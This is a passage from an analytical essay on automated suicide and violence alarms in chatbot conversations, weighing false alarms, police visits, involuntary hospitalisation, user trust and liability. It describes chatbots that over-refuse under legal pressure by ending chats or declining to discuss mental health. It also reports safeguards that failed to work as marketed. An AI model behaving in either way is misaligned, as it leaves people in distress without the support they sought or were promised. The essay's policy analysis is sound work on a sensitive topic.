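Most of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week did not die that week. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 14,000 a week. Even if all of them had used ChatGPT and described their plans in the week they died, they would have made up little more than 1 per cent of those users. Attempts are far more common than deaths, so a larger share of the users may have been in serious danger.

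These figures probably understate the value of an alarm about the member at 2 a.m., because a stated plan for the next few hours is better evidence than a medical history that suggests a higher risk over two years. However, Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* notes that, of the people who die by suicide, roughly half had told their doctors within the previous month that they did not intend to kill themselves. If some of them hide their intent from a chatbot too, a classifier that reads chats can't identify them.

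A case in Florida shows the same uncertainty about violence. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He had recorded her hobbies and the places she went, and planned to wait for her in a sports facility's car park. He said he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. OpenAI detected the messages, reviewed them and told the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

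The alarm was clearly right about what he said, but nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. If no human could have read the conversation, the police would probably not have learned who his intended victim was or when he planned to act.

### Evidence from school monitoring

Schools have more experience with automatic alarms than chatbot companies do. Thousands of American schools use software that scans students' documents, messages or searches for signs of suicide and violence. Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, has its staff check flagged material before alerting a school, which then decides what to do.

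Many alerts still turn out to be mistaken. In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents over ten months. Even with human checks at the company, school officials had to sort through many alerts, and they judged nearly two-thirds of the incidents to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. The figures cover several kinds of concern, so they do not give an error rate for suicide alone.

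According to the same investigation, officials in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts. The figures do not show how many of the students examined were in real danger, or whether the examinations helped them.

Human review can also fail to prevent serious harm. In Tennessee, Gaggle's software flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke to classmates about killing Mexicans. Police arrested and interrogated her, and she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the company intended the product to help schools intervene early without the police, and the school had not used it that way. A supplier of chatbot alarms would likewise be unable to control what the insurer or the police do with an alert.

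The benefits are also poorly measured. The research organisation RAND reported in 2023 that some school staff credited the software with identifying students they would otherwise have missed, but that there was hardly any evidence about its accuracy or its effect on suicides. A school cannot tell from such cases how many other students the software missed.

### Police visits and unwanted hospitalisation

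An alarm from an unreadable service would give the police less information than a school's alert, and they would have to check in person. Most such visits pass without violence, but the Washington Post identified 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which American police shot and killed the person they had been called to help. The risk per visit is unknown because there is no reliable national count of such visits. *AI and Suicide Prevention* reports that people consulted for it were particularly worried about minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence.

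Crisis lines rarely use emergency services; the American 988 line says fewer than 2 per cent of its calls lead to an emergency dispatch. Its counsellors can ask questions and agree on a plan with the caller. An automatic system would skip that conversation and report people to the police based on a score.

Hospitalisation can save the life of someone who would otherwise attempt suicide that night, but it can harm people whose danger is less clear. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where chance largely determines which doctor evaluates a patient. Some doctors hospitalise far more readily than others, so the researchers could compare similar people who got different decisions. Among patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not, hospitalisation nearly doubled the chance of dying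 by suicide or overdose in the next three months, and of being charged with a violent crime.

This finding matters for automatic alarms because they would bring many borderline cases to hospital. It does not show that doctors should send home a person with a clear plan and the means to carry it out. Nearly every doctor would admit that patient, and the study provides little evidence about such cases.

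At the higher error rate in the invented example, the alarm gives 22 false alerts for each correct one. Making 22 unnecessary phone calls from a nurse seems reasonable if it means reaching one person who means to die that night, but the same number of unnecessary police visits is much harder to justify. The insurer's design, in which the nurse phones first and sends an ambulance only if nobody answers, therefore removes much of the harm without improving the classifier. Some members will sleep through the call, though, so the insurer should expect to send some ambulances to people who don't need them.

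### Users who stop confiding

A false alarm hurts only the person it concerns, but an alarm system may change what every user is willing to write. The users with the most to lose are often those who have nowhere else to talk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people who use AI for emotional support, nearly all of whom had received a mental-health diagnosis at some time. In the previous year, 37 per cent had active suicidal thoughts and 15 per cent received no professional care. The sample does not represent chatbot users in general, but it shows that some people who confide in chatbots are at serious risk.

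Research on human services gives some reason for concern. Nev Jones and colleagues interviewed 40 young people who had been hospitalised against their will. Most said the experience had damaged their trust, and some later hid suicidal feelings even from clinicians they kept seeing. But these people had been through an intervention themselves, and a member who has only read about the insurer's alarm when signing up might react less strongly.

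On danger to others, the economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states that adopted different versions of the *Tarasoff* duty. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Justice Clark feared this result in his *Tarasoff* dissent. This is a single study, and states differ in many other ways that affect their murder rates, but it is a reason not to assume that a duty to report saves lives.

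An alarm also catches a smaller share of people in danger if some of them stop trusting it. If 100 of the 500 people in the invented example stopped mentioning their plans, the classifier would catch 90 per cent of the remaining 400, or 360 people instead of 450. The other 100 would also lose whatever help the chatbot's replies had given them.

### When no alarm goes out

The harm from failing to escalate is easiest to see in the lawsuits. Based on the scores in the Raines' complaint, an automatic alarm with a threshold of 90 per cent would have gone off 23 times for their son. In that case and in *Gavalas v. Google*, the software had detected something, and the families say nobody acted on it in time.

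These cases cannot show how often such an alarm would be right. They came to court because somebody died, and no company has published how many living users have similar scores. OpenAI also says the Raines' original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. Still, 23 high scores for one person are stronger evidence than a single high score, and a system that counted repeated warnings could have a lower false-alarm rate.

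Systems with human reviewers can also fail to send an alert. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, and found that its protections were not working as marketed. Parents who believed the announcements would expect the chatbot to tell them if their child was in trouble, but Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reports that it did not do so reliably. Reviewers cannot act on a chat that the software never passes to them, and OpenAI had acknowledged a year earlier, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

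Reviewers may also have too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. In the invented example, checking all 10,445 alarms for five minutes each would take about 870 hours a year, a workload one insurer could manage. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had just one conversation a week, the same checks would take more than 40,000 times as long.

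### Would more liability make chatbots less helpful?

Law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh argue that liability would lead AI companies to overreact to signs of distress. As Techdirt presents their case, a company that may be liable for any conversation later linked to a death cannot tell in advance which conversations those will be, so it will protect itself by showing the 988 helpline at the slightest sign of distress, by ending the chat or by refusing to discuss mental health. Some users find such responses shaming or frustrating, especially if they already know about the helpline, and they may move to places with less support.

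Miers and Yeh point to benefits of chatbots that lawsuits leave out. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. Miers and Yeh also suggest that people speak more openly to chatbots because the companies generally do not call the police. They propose a legal shield modelled on Section 230, so that companies can build better detection and refer users to trained people without increasing their legal risk.

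Their critics can fairly object to part of this, because the Replika survey relied on self-reports and could not include anyone who had died after using a chatbot. A reader commented on Techdirt's article that a physical product that sometimes persuaded people to kill themselves would be off the shelves at once, however useful others found it. Fear of lawsuits can also push a company to test its safeguards, and a broad liability shield would weaken that pressure.

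Both sides are partly right, because the effect depends on what the company is liable for. If courts punish missed deaths but never false alarms, companies will set their thresholds low and leave users and the police to deal with the false alarms. Liability for failing to test an alarm, measure its errors or respond to it gives companies a reason to improve it, without requiring anyone to predict a suicide from a chat.

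### What removing the reviewer changes

Stamatis and colleagues set their judge to flag generously because clinicians would check its work afterwards. A designer who removes that check cannot simply keep the same threshold. In the invented example, all 10,445 alarms would go out without a reviewer, and 4 per cent would be correct. If a reviewer confirmed 90 per cent of the correct alarms and dismissed 95 per cent of the false ones, about 905 would go out, and 45 per cent would be correct.

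| | Likely effect of removing the reviewer | What has been measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Rises a little at the same threshold, because nobody wrongly dismisses an emergency; falls if the designer raises the threshold to limit false alarms | Six real cases in the Ash random sample, too few for a firm estimate |
| False alarms | Every one goes out | Five in 594 for the Ash judge; nothing comparable for threats to others |
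| Share of alarms that are correct | Falls, unless the classifier improves greatly | About 55% for content on Ash; unknown for imminent danger |
| Delay | Falls by as much as an hour, going by OpenAI's target for Trusted Contact | Actual review times are unpublished |
| Harm from each false alarm | Rises, because the responder knows less | Harms of police visits and hospitalisation in general, but not those that chatbot alarms cause |
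| Willingness to confide | Could rise because no stranger reads the chat, or fall because software may call someone | No published study has compared the two |

For suicide alarms, the insurer's nurse would do part of the missing review, since a phone call can establish that a member is safe. Members could also cancel some false alarms themselves.

The insurer could fill some of these gaps by recording what the nurse found on each call and publishing the totals. After a year it would know roughly what share of its suicide alerts were correct. It would know much less about the emergencies it had missed, because a member who wrote nothing alarming and then died would not have triggered an alert.
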